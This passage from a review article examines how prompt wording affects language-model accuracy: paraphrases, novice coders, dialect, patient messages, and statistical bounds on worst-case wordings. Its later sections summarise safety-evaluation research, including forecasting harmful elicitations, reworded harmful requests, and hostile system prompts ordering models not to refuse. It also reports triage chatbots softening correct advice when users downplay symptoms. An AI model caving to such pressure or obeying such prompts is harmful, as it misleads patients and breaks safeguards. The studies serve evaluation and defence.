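GPT-4o wrote the *Brittlebench* paraphrases, which may have made them easier for models than paraphrases written by people. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may standardise the language of a question or produce text that suits other models. If so, the test understates the harm from human rewordings.

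These explanations could be tested on existing data. The *Brittlebench* runs marked each question right or wrong under each paraphrase. Those marks could be used to calculate case-level worst performance, which counts a question as right only if the model answers the original and all three paraphrases correctly. This would show whether Opus 4.5 is really steady or whether its newly right and newly wrong answers cancel out.

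### Did the meaning survive?

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives examples showing that shared words are a poor guide to meaning. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but have no words in common. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning.

Many rewordings fall between these extremes, and whether they keep the meaning depends on what the reader knows and what answer the user needs. "My dog is sick" can replace "My chihuahua is sick" in most conversations, but not in a question about a safe dose of medicine. "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" only if the reader already knows what kind of club it was.

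In *PromptRobust*, five volunteers compared a sample of 100 edited prompts with their originals and accepted at least 85% of them. They rejected an instruction to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'", where the original said "choose". They accepted one that asked the model to resolve a mathematical "answer" instead of a "question". Because the search keeps the edits that hurt most, edits that changed the meaning may account for more than their share of the average loss. Zhu, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the unacceptable prompts and still found large falls in performance.

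Romanou and colleagues checked only that a reader could still find the correct answer. A GPT-5 judge compared 2,400 damaged questions with their originals and failed only five, so the paper claims that 99.8% keep all crucial information. The damage in the failed questions included splitting "greater than" and deleting "of" or "to" from a statement about quantities.

The human check is less reassuring. Three experts read a smaller sample of prompts with the same four kinds of damage and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. If the judge passed almost everything in that sample, the experts must have objected to about 6% of it. They also agreed with one another only 89% of the time, and two experts can disagree only if one of them thinks the damage mattered. The experts also saw the original beside the damaged version, which makes it easier to see what a garbled sentence was meant to say.

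In a separate check, experts rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. This supports the paraphrases' quality, but a high rating does not guarantee that a paraphrase leaves the answer unchanged.

Cao and colleagues report no second reader or error rate for their manual corrections. Their instructions to GPT-4 include a sample paraphrase that changes "I have this text" to "I possess this text", which few fluent speakers would write. The "email topic" example shows that the corrections left some odd substitutions in place.

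Faulty rewordings distort a minimum score more than an average. Suppose a model answers every version correctly as written, but the tester marks all responses against the answer to the original question. The table shows the effect with ten rewordings of each question, assuming that faulty rewordings occur at random and always change the correct answer.

| Rewordings that change the answer | Fall in average score | False case-level gap |
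|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| 2% | 2 points | 18 points |
| 6% | 6 points | 46 points |
| 15% | 15 points | 80 points |

Real errors do less harm than the table suggests, because many rewordings that change a prompt's meaning don't change the answer. But a 2% error rate is hard to rule out by reading a sample, and it could account for 18 points.

A stronger check would give people only the reworded prompt and ask them to answer it or, for an open-ended request, to write down what the user wants. If they respond as they would to the original, a model's failure on that wording can be attributed to the model rather than to a change in the request. Checking only the lowest-scoring wording of each request, with a few others as controls, would reduce the work, because the lowest-scoring wordings determine the case-level worst score.

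## How do ordinary users' wordings compare with benchmark and expert prompts?

Most of the rewordings discussed so far came from language models, search programs or researchers. Ordinary people phrase their requests differently, and in many ways. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), in a discussion of search engines, cites studies of user populations that found more than fifty different queries for a single information need.

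An ordinary user may do worse than an expert because the model handles the user's phrasing less well, because the user left out a fact the model needed, or because the user misread a good answer. Only the first of these is an effect of wording, since a request that lacks a fact is not equivalent to one that includes it. Four success rates would separate the causes:

- E is the model's success rate on an expert's version of the request.
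- C is its success rate on users' versions that contain every necessary fact.
- U is its success rate on all users' versions.
- D is the share of users who end up with the right answer or decision.

`E − D = (E − C) + (C − U) + (U − D)`

The three brackets are the losses from wording, missing information and misreading. The misreading loss can be negative, because a knowledgeable user may spot a wrong answer and ignore it.

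Users who can't tell good wordings from bad ones can expect the average score of the wordings they use, weighted by how often they use each. In RobustAlpacaEval, the mean score across paraphrases was well above the worst and well below the best, but real users may not write like its paraphrases.

### Instructions a model has seen before

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked whether models do better with instructions used in their training. They had 36 graduate students in language processing write new instructions for tasks from two benchmarks. The table compares five open models' accuracy with the training instructions and the new ones, with the standard deviation across instructions in brackets.

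| Model | Instructions seen in training | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3 (1.7) | 54.2 (5.1) |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4 (2.1) | 59.2 (5.2) |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 (2.3) | 49.8 (2.8) |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1 (2.3) | 38.5 (4.7) |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1 (2.3) | 43.9 (4.9) |

The paper gives the last standard deviation as 14.0, but its figures for the four task types average 4.9. The text gives the average loss as over five points, while the losses in the table average 3.8.

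The spread roughly doubled, from 2.1 points to 4.5. A developer who wrote one new instruction therefore lost a little on average and was more likely to write a bad one. Flan-T5-11B did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct instruction it had never seen.

Specialists wrote these wordings, so they show little about the general public, and all five models are obsolete. The result does show that a benchmark score can overstate the accuracy people get with their own wording if the test template resembles the training data.

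### Beginners who ask for code

The best data on novices come from *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Eighty students who had taken one programming course wrote its 1,749 prompts for 48 small problems, each working on eight. They saw a function's name, its inputs and a few test cases, and described in English what the function should do. OpenAI's Codex then wrote the code, the system ran the tests, and the student could try again.

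Only 187 of the 637 first attempts (29%) succeeded. Codex had produced a working solution to every problem from an expert's description, so it was capable of solving them. Babe and colleagues then ran each prompt 200 times on other models. Prompts that had failed at the first attempt passed 2% to 11% of the time, depending on the model, and those that had succeeded passed 31% to 65% of the time.

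In one problem, the function must turn numbers into letters and start a new string at every −1. The model's code passed the tests 80% of the time with one student's description and never with another's. The second description doesn't mention that the letters must be capitals, which the tests require, so the gap may be due to missing information rather than wording.

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, used the same prompts to separate the two causes. To test wording, they replaced technical terms with alternatives that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer", and ran each version 200 times on two Llama 3.1 models. Most of the 65 replacements had little or no effect. Correcting students' loose terms did not reliably help, but inserting some loose terms did harm. The most harmful was "set" in place of "list", probably because a set is a different data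 type in Python.

To test whether missing information affected success, teachers of introductory programming listed the facts needed for each of 33 problems and marked which ones each prompt contained. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they included every fact and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. One typical failed prompt described a grocery bill correctly but didn't say to round the total to two decimal places.

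The 46-point difference probably overstates the effect of information somewhat, because the annotators based their lists partly on what successful prompts contained. The wording test changed only one kind of term at a time, so rewording a whole request could still have a larger effect.

Some prompts that included every necessary fact still failed because of their wording. In one, a student wrote "If the key is a planet", and the model took "planet" to mean the function's input, which was named `planets`. The code therefore checked whether each key was in the input, which was always true.

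Students often responded to failure by rewording their prompts when they should have added information. Students who got into a cycle, where a new prompt led back to a failure they had already seen, had a 30% chance of eventually succeeding, compared with 72% for students who never did. About three-quarters of the edits made in these cycles only rephrased or adjusted facts already in the prompt.

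Novices' wording can also match benchmark wording. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people used an assistant while taking a test, and the novices often typed the exam question almost word for word, although the researchers had told them not to. Their queries were longer than the experts' and contained more jargon. Novices have little trouble with wording when they can copy a written question, whereas the students in *StudentEval* had to work out the question themselves.

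Some evidence suggests that rewriting users' questions can improve models' answers. *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes* (2024) trained a model to rewrite each question before another model answered it. On K-QA, a set of medical questions, every model tested gave its most complete answers to the rewritten versions. On TruthfulQA, rewriting made answers more truthful but less informative. The models tested are now old. A rewriter can also add detail as well as change the phrasing, so the gain may not come from wording alone.

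### Dialect

Having dialect speakers reword questions while keeping all the facts comes close to a pure test of wording. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English, a variety with its own grammar and conversational norms, to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven benchmarks of code, mathematics, logic and planning. Other people checked that each rewrite kept the essential information and sent back those that didn't.

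| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Average of 13 models, asked directly | 59.7% | 52.9% |

Most of GPT-4o's 11.6-point drop comes from AsyncHow, a planning benchmark that supplies about a fifth of the questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on those questions fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, which accounts for about 9 of the 11.6 points. When it reasoned step by step, its accuracy on them fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%. Among the strong models, o1, which reasons before it answers, lost the least, but its drop was still statistically significant. Lin and colleagues ran these tests in late 2024, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

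Part of the loss may come from models having seen the original questions in training, since HumanEval and GSM8K are widely published. That would give the original wording an advantage over any new version, whatever its dialect. Standard English rewrites by the same kind of annotators would show how large that advantage is.

Lin and colleagues also artificially inserted features of the dialect into the standard questions. This lowered performance less than the human rewritings did, which fits the suggestion by Romanou and colleagues that models may perform better on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones.

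Recent dialect studies mostly don't measure whether answers are correct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models favored standard English when continuing a text, even one written in African American English. De Timmerman (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini extracts from recorded conversations and asked for the next turn. The models used fewer features of the dialect than the human speakers did, and Gemini used the fewest with reasoning switched on. Speakers may well dislike a reply that shifts register, but neither result shows that models answer dialect speakers' questions incorrectly.

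### English as a second language

The largest recent study to start from real chat logs is *Lost in Translation* by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026). They took writing requests that Chinese speakers had typed to chatbots and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of skill, from very poor to excellent. The levels varied separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting). They then gave 34 open models the same 5,000 translated requests.

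A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, using a good translation of the original request to check them against what the user had wanted. Each prompt quality was rated on a four-point scale, and a one-point rise was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the answer's score, depending on the quality. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.21 points. Moving from the bottom to the top of the scale on the most influential quality would therefore correspond to a rise of about 0.4 points, roughly the same as two tenfold increases in model size.

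Wording does not account for all of this, because content was one of the two most influential qualities. For the lowest level of content, the translator was instructed to express vague ideas that show little grasp of the topic, and such a prompt probably leaves out things the user meant to say. The other influential quality, mechanics, is much closer to a pure change of form. Among pairs of prompts with similar meaning, better mechanics still went with better answers, while better grammar went with slightly worse ones.

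The judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.55 with people's scores, and human raters gave the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. The effects are small on average, but these two sources of error make their exact size hard to determine.

The requests were real, but a model imitated the weak English, and its mistakes may differ from those of a person whose first language is Chinese. *Native Design Bias* (2024) found a similar pattern with human writers. Performance differed between prompts from native and non-native speakers of English, and the gap was larger when the native speakers came from the United States, Britain or Canada. Performance also changed substantially when the model was told or inferred whether the user was a native speaker, so some of the gap may come from assumptions about the writer.

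### Messages from patients

Small flaws in a question's wording matter more when the answer is medical advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited patients' questions in nine ways that should not affect treatment. They checked whether four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) still gave the same advice about managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician and using resources such as tests.

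They sampled each answer three times and measured how often the advice changed when the model got the original message again. The table subtracts this random variation. The middle column shows the extra share of cases in which advice about self-management changed, and the last column shows the extra share in which the model wrongly told a patient who needed care to manage at home.

| Edit | Advice changed | Care wrongly reduced |
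|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "I suppose") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so the model must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost, as in the paraphrase studies. A hospital that checked only average accuracy would miss the patients whom the model now wrongly told to stay at home.

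Llama-3-8B added the colourful and uncertain language to the edited messages and a program added the typos and extra spaces, so no patient wrote them. Uncertain language may also carry information. A patient who says they "maybe" have chest pain is reporting something weaker than one who says they have it, and a careful doctor might give the two patients different advice.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, therefore gave edited cases to people as well. Thirty-six medical students and four models answered the same three treatment questions for 800 versions of clinical cases. To measure steadiness, the study used the mutual information between answers to the original and edited versions, which is the amount that one answer reveals about the other:

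`MI = Σ P(a, b) · log( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) )`

Here a and b are the yes-or-no answers to the original and the edited case. Mutual information was higher for the students, and the study concludes that models are more sensitive than clinicians to gender and style.

That conclusion is shaky, because mutual information also depends on how often each answer occurs. The models almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended extra resources. If a model answers no 99% of the time, its mutual information can't exceed about 0.06 (with natural logarithms), even if no edit changes its answer, while someone who answers yes 40% of the time can reach 0.67. The students' higher figures may partly reflect their more varied answers. It would be fairer to compare the share of answers that changed after an edit, minus the share that change when the same question is repeated.

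The models were more cautious than the students, who recommended self-management about 37 percentage points more often. This difference was much larger than the effect of any edit.

### What people leave out, and what they misread

Users often leave out information when they talk to models about health. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found users in large chat logs who gave incomplete context and asked leading questions that invite the model to agree. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example "I feel dizzy." If the user also has weakness on one side of the body, the right advice is to call for emergency help. If the user has only skipped a meal and soon recovers, brief advice on self-care might be enough. The model couldn't distinguish these cases from any rewording of "I feel dizzy," so the best reply is probably a question.

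The model's reply to the same message was also easy to misread. It combined self-care advice, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, so a person without medical training could not easily tell what to do next. A marker who checked only whether the reply contained the correct advice would pass it.

Some differences between prompts are hard to classify as wording or information. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users to test triage chatbots, which advise patients on how urgently they need care. In several cases a chatbot correctly told the user to seek care, then softened its advice when the user played the symptom down without adding a new clinical fact. A user who says "it's probably nothing" changes the tone, but may also be reporting how bad the symptom feels.

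A model's accuracy alone doesn't show how well its users will do. In a review of self-triage studies, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, language models chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 70.0% of cases on average, depending on the study, and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. These figures are for models and people working separately. A person who consults a model could do better than either, or could lose the model's advantage by asking badly or misreading the answer.

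Bean and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised study in which members of the public used language models to assess medical scenarios. This design allows readers to compare the models' accuracy alone with the accuracy of people who consult them, so the study's results, rather than the review's ranges, indicate how much accuracy is lost between the two.

### The worst wording that real users write

No published study appears to report a model's worst performance on each case across wordings that real users wrote for the same need. The dialect study has only one rewriting of each question, so it cannot measure the worst performance across several rewritings. Zhou and colleagues made up to 14 English versions of each request but tested a random 5,000 of the 190,911 versions, so most requests in the sample probably appear only once.

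*StudentEval* comes closest to measuring worst-prompt performance on ordinary users' wordings. It has at least 14 prompts for each problem, and with 200 runs per prompt, a pass rate of 80% has a standard deviation of only about 3 points. Babe and colleagues report the average pass rate for each problem, not the lowest. The lowest would be near zero for most problems, since each problem has about 14 failed first or last attempts, which rarely passed on a second model either. But many of those prompts lack a necessary fact, so the lowest pass rate would mostly measure missing information.

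A researcher could get round this by using the marks made by Lucchetti and colleagues to keep only the prompts that contain every necessary fact. The researcher could then use half of the 200 runs to find the lowest-scoring prompt for each problem and the other half to estimate that prompt's true pass rate. Each problem would also need the same number of prompts, preferably from different students, because one student's attempts tend to be edits of the same text.

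The result would apply only to beginners at three American colleges describing short Python functions, but it would give the first direct estimate of how much worse models perform on the worst wording people actually use than on the average one.

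## What can be guaranteed about wordings nobody has tested?

No finite test can show that a model does well under every wording of a request, because people can phrase a request in endlessly many ways. Even a thousand good answers don't guarantee a good answer to the next wording. Testing a sample of wordings can support a weaker claim about how common bad wordings are.

That claim needs a stated prompt distribution, meaning a population of wordings and how often each occurs. It also needs a loss, a number measuring how bad an answer is, and test wordings drawn independently from the distribution. It needs a confidence level, 1 − δ, the share of repeated tests in which the method would give a true claim.

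*Lumos* (2025), which describes a system for certifying language models, gives the example of a claim that a model responds safely to a random prompt from a distribution of harm-eliciting prompts with probability at least 0.99. To check such a claim, a tester draws prompts from the distribution, counts the safe responses and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion that is valid at any sample size.

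### The worst of n wordings

Suppose a tester draws n wordings of one request independently, scores each one and calls the lowest score m. The tester wants to know how many untested wordings would score lower than m.

Take the lowest-scoring 5% of wordings in the distribution, or more generally the lowest-scoring share ε. Each draw misses this group with probability 1 − ε, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If even one draw lands in the group, at most a share ε of the distribution scores below m. The claim "at most ε of wordings score below m" is therefore false with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives

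`ε = 1 − δ^(1/n)`

| Wordings tested | Largest share that could score below the worst one, 95% confidence | Same, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24% | 34% |
| 22 | 13% | 19% |
| 59 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

If n wordings are drawn independently at random and tested, the chance that another wording from the same distribution scores worse than all of them is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n when n is large. This holds for any distribution and any scoring method, but it limits only how common worse wordings are, not how much worse they are. After 59 wordings, the bound still allows 5% of wordings to score zero.

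The eleven wordings in RobustAlpacaEval are not independent draws from any stated population, because ten of them are paraphrases of the eleventh. Even if they were independent draws, we could be 95% confident only that no more than 24% of all wordings are worse than the worst one tested.

The bound also covers only one request at a time. If a tester computes bounds for 100 requests at 95% confidence each, around five of the bounds could be false. To be 95% confident that all 100 hold, the tester can set δ to 0.0005 for each request. Each request then needs 11 wordings for a bound of 50% and 149 for a bound of 5%.

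### Repeat noise and repeated requests

If each wording is run only once, the bound applies to pairs of a wording and one random answer. It limits the share of such pairs that score below the worst pair sampled, not the share of wordings with a low true success rate. In the earlier example of a false gap, eleven single runs nearly always include a wrong answer. The worst score is then 0, and the bound is useless because no score can be lower.

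When answers are marked only right or wrong, it is better to count failures. With no failures in n draws, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is the same 1 − δ^(1/n). For 59 draws, the limit is 5% with no failures and about 13% with three. It bounds how often a user who picks a wording from the distribution gets a bad answer, whether because of the wording or by chance.

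Telling a bad wording from an unlucky run takes repeated runs. If the worst of 59 wordings averages 75% over 20 runs, then with 95% confidence, at most 5% of all wordings would average less than 75% over 20 runs. A wording with a true success rate of 60% or lower has at least an 87% chance of averaging less than 75%, so at most 5% ÷ 0.87, or 5.7%, of all wordings can have a true success rate that low.

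The sample size depends on what the claim is about. Fifty-nine wordings of one request count as 59 draws for a claim about that request, but as only one draw for a claim about requests in general. If success depended only on the request and not on its wording, 59 good answers would let us conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate on new requests is at most 95%.

Most tests fall between these extremes. With R requests, W wordings of each, and a share ρ of the variance in marks lying between requests, the test gives about as precise an average as this many independent prompts:

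`effective number = R · W / (1 + (W − 1) · ρ)`

Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score is the share of variance that lies within questions, so ρ is 1 minus that score. If a model's brittleness is one quarter, 100 requests with eleven wordings each give about as much information as 129 independent prompts. A tester who treated them as 1,100 independent prompts would report an interval about a third as wide as it should be.

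Li and colleagues avoided this mistake in their rewording check. Their 262 prompts came from 34 families of similar physical situations, and they computed intervals by resampling whole families. That is probably part of why their intervals are wide.

### Measures of the bad tail

An average can hide a small group of very bad answers, and the single worst score depends heavily on the number of draws. Two measures from finance fall between them. The value at risk, or quantile risk, at level β is the smallest loss that at least a share β of answers do not exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − β of answers:

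`CVaR_β = 1/(1 − β) · ∫ from β to 1 of Q(u) du`

where Q(u) is the quantile risk at level u. For example, suppose eight wordings of a request have a loss of 0.1, one has 0.4 and one has 1.0. The average loss is 0.22. The quantile risk at level 0.8 is only 0.1, because eight of the ten wordings do no worse than that. The CVaR at the same level is 0.7, the average of the two bad wordings.

The order-statistic bound above limits quantile risk. After 59 independent wordings, the largest loss seen is an upper limit on the 95% quantile with 95% confidence. If losses lie between 0 and 1, it also limits CVaR. For example, if the largest loss seen is 0.4, then with the same confidence at most half of the worst tenth of wordings have a loss above 0.4. Since no loss exceeds 1, the average loss over that tenth is at most 0.7.

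### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, use these measures to choose a system prompt. The method has five steps:

1. An organisation writes candidate prompts. In one example, five instructions combined with five sample exchanges make 25 candidates.
2. It collects a validation set of queries, drawn independently from the population that the product will serve.
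3. It runs the model on every query under every candidate and computes a loss for each answer, such as a toxicity score.
4. For each candidate, it computes an upper bound on the chosen risk, with a correction for the number of candidates.
5. It accepts the candidates whose upper bound is below a limit α. It can then pick the most helpful of them using the same data.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of validation set, every accepted prompt has a true risk of at most α. Reusing the data in the last step does not invalidate this guarantee, because the bounds hold for all accepted prompts at once.

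For an average loss, the simplest upper bound is Hoeffding's. With K candidates and n queries it is

`true average ≤ measured average + √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) )`

At 95% confidence, testing one prompt on 500 queries gives a margin of 5.5 points on a 0–100 scale. Testing 20 prompts raises the margin to 7.7 points, and increasing the number of queries to 3,500 then lowers it to 2.9. Zollo and colleagues also use a tighter bound, but any such margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries.

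Their chatbot experiment tested 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries with Flan-T5-XXL, a model that is now obsolete. They wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. On new queries, the prompt with the best helpfulness score broke this limit, while the most helpful prompt their method accepted stayed within it. The two prompts are nearly the same length and tone. The first tells the chatbot to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the second tells it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. Asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model gave a method under the first prompt and refused under the second.

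The method can also correct for a validation set that differs from the real queries, if the organisation has unscored examples of the real ones. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart estimates how much more common each validation query is in real use than in the validation set. The method keeps each validation query with a probability proportional to that estimate, so that the remaining set resembles the real queries. It then computes the bound on that set and widens it to allow for errors in the estimates.

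To test this, Zollo and colleagues used about 40,000 scored ordinary queries to bound the median toxicity of answers to about 39,000 deliberately harmful ones. The uncorrected bound failed because it was 0.00078, slightly below the true figure of 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was about 19 times the true figure.

Prompt Risk Control limits the risk over user queries for a given system prompt. Users' wordings enter only as part of those queries, so a particular wording can fail every time if it is rare enough. Zollo and colleagues warn that the method gives no guarantee to any individual. The method may also accept none of the candidate prompts, which means the model needs improving before any of them can meet the limit.

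The method assumes that the organisation wrote the candidates before looking at the validation results. If it rewrote a prompt after each failure and tested again on the same queries, a version would eventually pass by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for prompts that tell a model to block or allow each incoming message. The limit applies to the missed-attack rate, the share of malicious messages that the model lets through.

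Their simpler procedure generates N prompts from separate training data and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each at confidence 1 − δ/N. To certify a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, a single prompt needs 59 attacks with no misses, while each of 20 prompts needs 117. The second procedure rewrites prompts using feedback from the certification data, but it limits that feedback to coarse or partial results so that the search can't overfit to those attacks. On four data sets, the chosen prompts stayed within the target rate on new attacks. Jawad and colleagues report that the adaptive search helps most when the fixed set contains no good prompt that passes.

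### Forecasting the tail

The bounds so far require many draws to cover rare failures. A failing wording that turns up once in a million requests matters for a product that answers a million requests, but few testers can run the three million tests needed to bound a rate that low.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. For each query they measure its elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the worst to expect among n queries. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

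`ψ = −log(−log p)`

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima and minima, implies that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of such a score takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b. Setting that share to 1/n gives

`ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a`

They fit a (which is negative) and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability.

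For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 exceeds an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and one in 1,000 exceeds 1%. The straight line through these two points predicts that one query in 10,000 exceeds 4.6% and one in 100,000 exceeds 13%. If the prediction holds, a model that looked nearly safe in the test would often fail on its worst query in use.

Their main test resembles the problem of untested wordings. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, but the absolute error averaged less than 0.02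 because many of the probabilities were very small.

These figures are for the probability that a model outputs one fixed sentence of instructions, which the tester can compute without sampling. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that signals useful instructions. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

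Estimating a small elicitation probability by sampling is expensive, because a harmful answer may appear only once in 10,000 tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample k answers x from the copy and reweight them:

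`estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ [ p_original(x) / p_copy(x) ] · h(x)`

The function h(x) is 1 if a judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. If the copy writes a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10 and the original writes the same answer with probability 1 in 10,000, that answer counts as 0.001 of a failure. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

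They then had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model. The risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Choosing the worst of 25 estimates inflates the figure somewhat, but ordinary sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers in fewer tries.

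If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

`P(worst risk > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ`

For example, if 1% of queries exceed the threshold, a set of 100 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries and reliably predicted the worst risk among the other 70%.

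They split the pooled rewordings at random, so almost all of the 309 requests had rewordings in both parts. The result therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of requests the tester has already covered, which is the question of this section, but not forecasts about new requests. It also comes from open models with up to about 14 billion parameters that answer without reasoning first.

### Bounds without sampling answers

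Sampling can't show that a rare harm is possible until a sample contains it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if no sample is harmful, the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of harm is zero.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes the noise from repeated sampling by adding up probabilities. The program reads the model's next-token probabilities and explores the possible answers as a branching tree, always extending the most probable unfinished answer. A fixed rule, such as a pattern search or a toxicity classifier, marks each finished answer as acceptable or not. The total probability of the acceptable answers found so far is a lower bound on the chance of an acceptable answer, and one minus the total probability of the unacceptable answers found so far is an upper bound.

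In one illustration, the prompt asks for a command that lists files, and the rule forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight runs of the model, acceptable answers account for 58% of the probability and unacceptable ones for 9%. The remaining 33% is unexplored, so the chance of an acceptable answer is guaranteed to be between 58% and 91%.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if BEAVER proves that the chance of an unacceptable answer is above 10%. They drew 300 prompts at random from each of three populations and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of each population that BEAVER would certify as risky. The table gives the number of risky prompts out of 300 and the interval.

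| Model | Leaks a real email address | Writes insecure code | Writes toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 (45–57%) | 103 (29–40%) | 54 (14–23%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 (43–54%) | 117 (33–45%) | 281 (90–96%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 (48–60%) | 120 (34–46%) | 262 (83–91%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 (47–58%) | 97 (27–38%) | 93 (26–37%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 (45–56%) | 155 (46–57%) | 279 (90–96%) |

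The high shares reflect the choice of population. Each prompt combines one of 32 to 50 fixed requests with a system prompt that urges the model to misbehave. A generator built these system prompts by inserting extra instructions, such as an order not to refuse, throughout a stock persona. Because the requests are fixed, the certificate covers variations in the hostile system prompt but not paraphrases of the request. The method would work equally well on a population of paraphrases.

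The certificates also prove risk much more often than safety. For insecure code, BEAVER certified 103 of Qwen3-4B's 300 prompts as risky and 54 as safe, and left 143 undecided, so the true share of risky prompts in that sample could be anywhere from 34% to 82%.

Verification took about two minutes per prompt for answers of at most 32 tokens, and the number of branches grows quickly with answer length. The tester also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which companies with closed models seldom provide. The bounds hold only for sampling at temperature 1, where the model's probabilities are used unchanged.

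### What breaks the guarantees

**Users unlike the sample.** A bound on the failure rate holds for the distribution that the tester sampled. If a share λ of real users phrase requests in ways outside that distribution, the only certain limit on the overall failure rate is

`(1 − λ) · ε + λ`

A 5% bound on the failure rate becomes 14.5% if one user in ten writes unlike anyone in the test, because all of those users' prompts could fail. The dialect results showed that a language model's paraphrases are not a safe substitute for users' own wordings. The shift correction in Prompt Risk Control helps only if the tester has examples of the real queries. Attackers can also use the system's answers to search for failures, so independent draws from last month's attacks are a poor model of next month's. Jones and colleagues leave such shifts out of their forecasts.

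Every method here certifies one fixed model, so the guarantee doesn't carry over when the model is updated. Zollo and colleagues note that their method works with a model behind an online service only if the provider doesn't change it unnoticed, and that the sampling temperature must stay the same. The shift correction doesn't cover an update, because it assumes that the same query still gets the same distribution of losses. The organisation has to run the validation set again on the new model. The old queries still give a valid bound if nobody has used them to tune the new model or its prompt.

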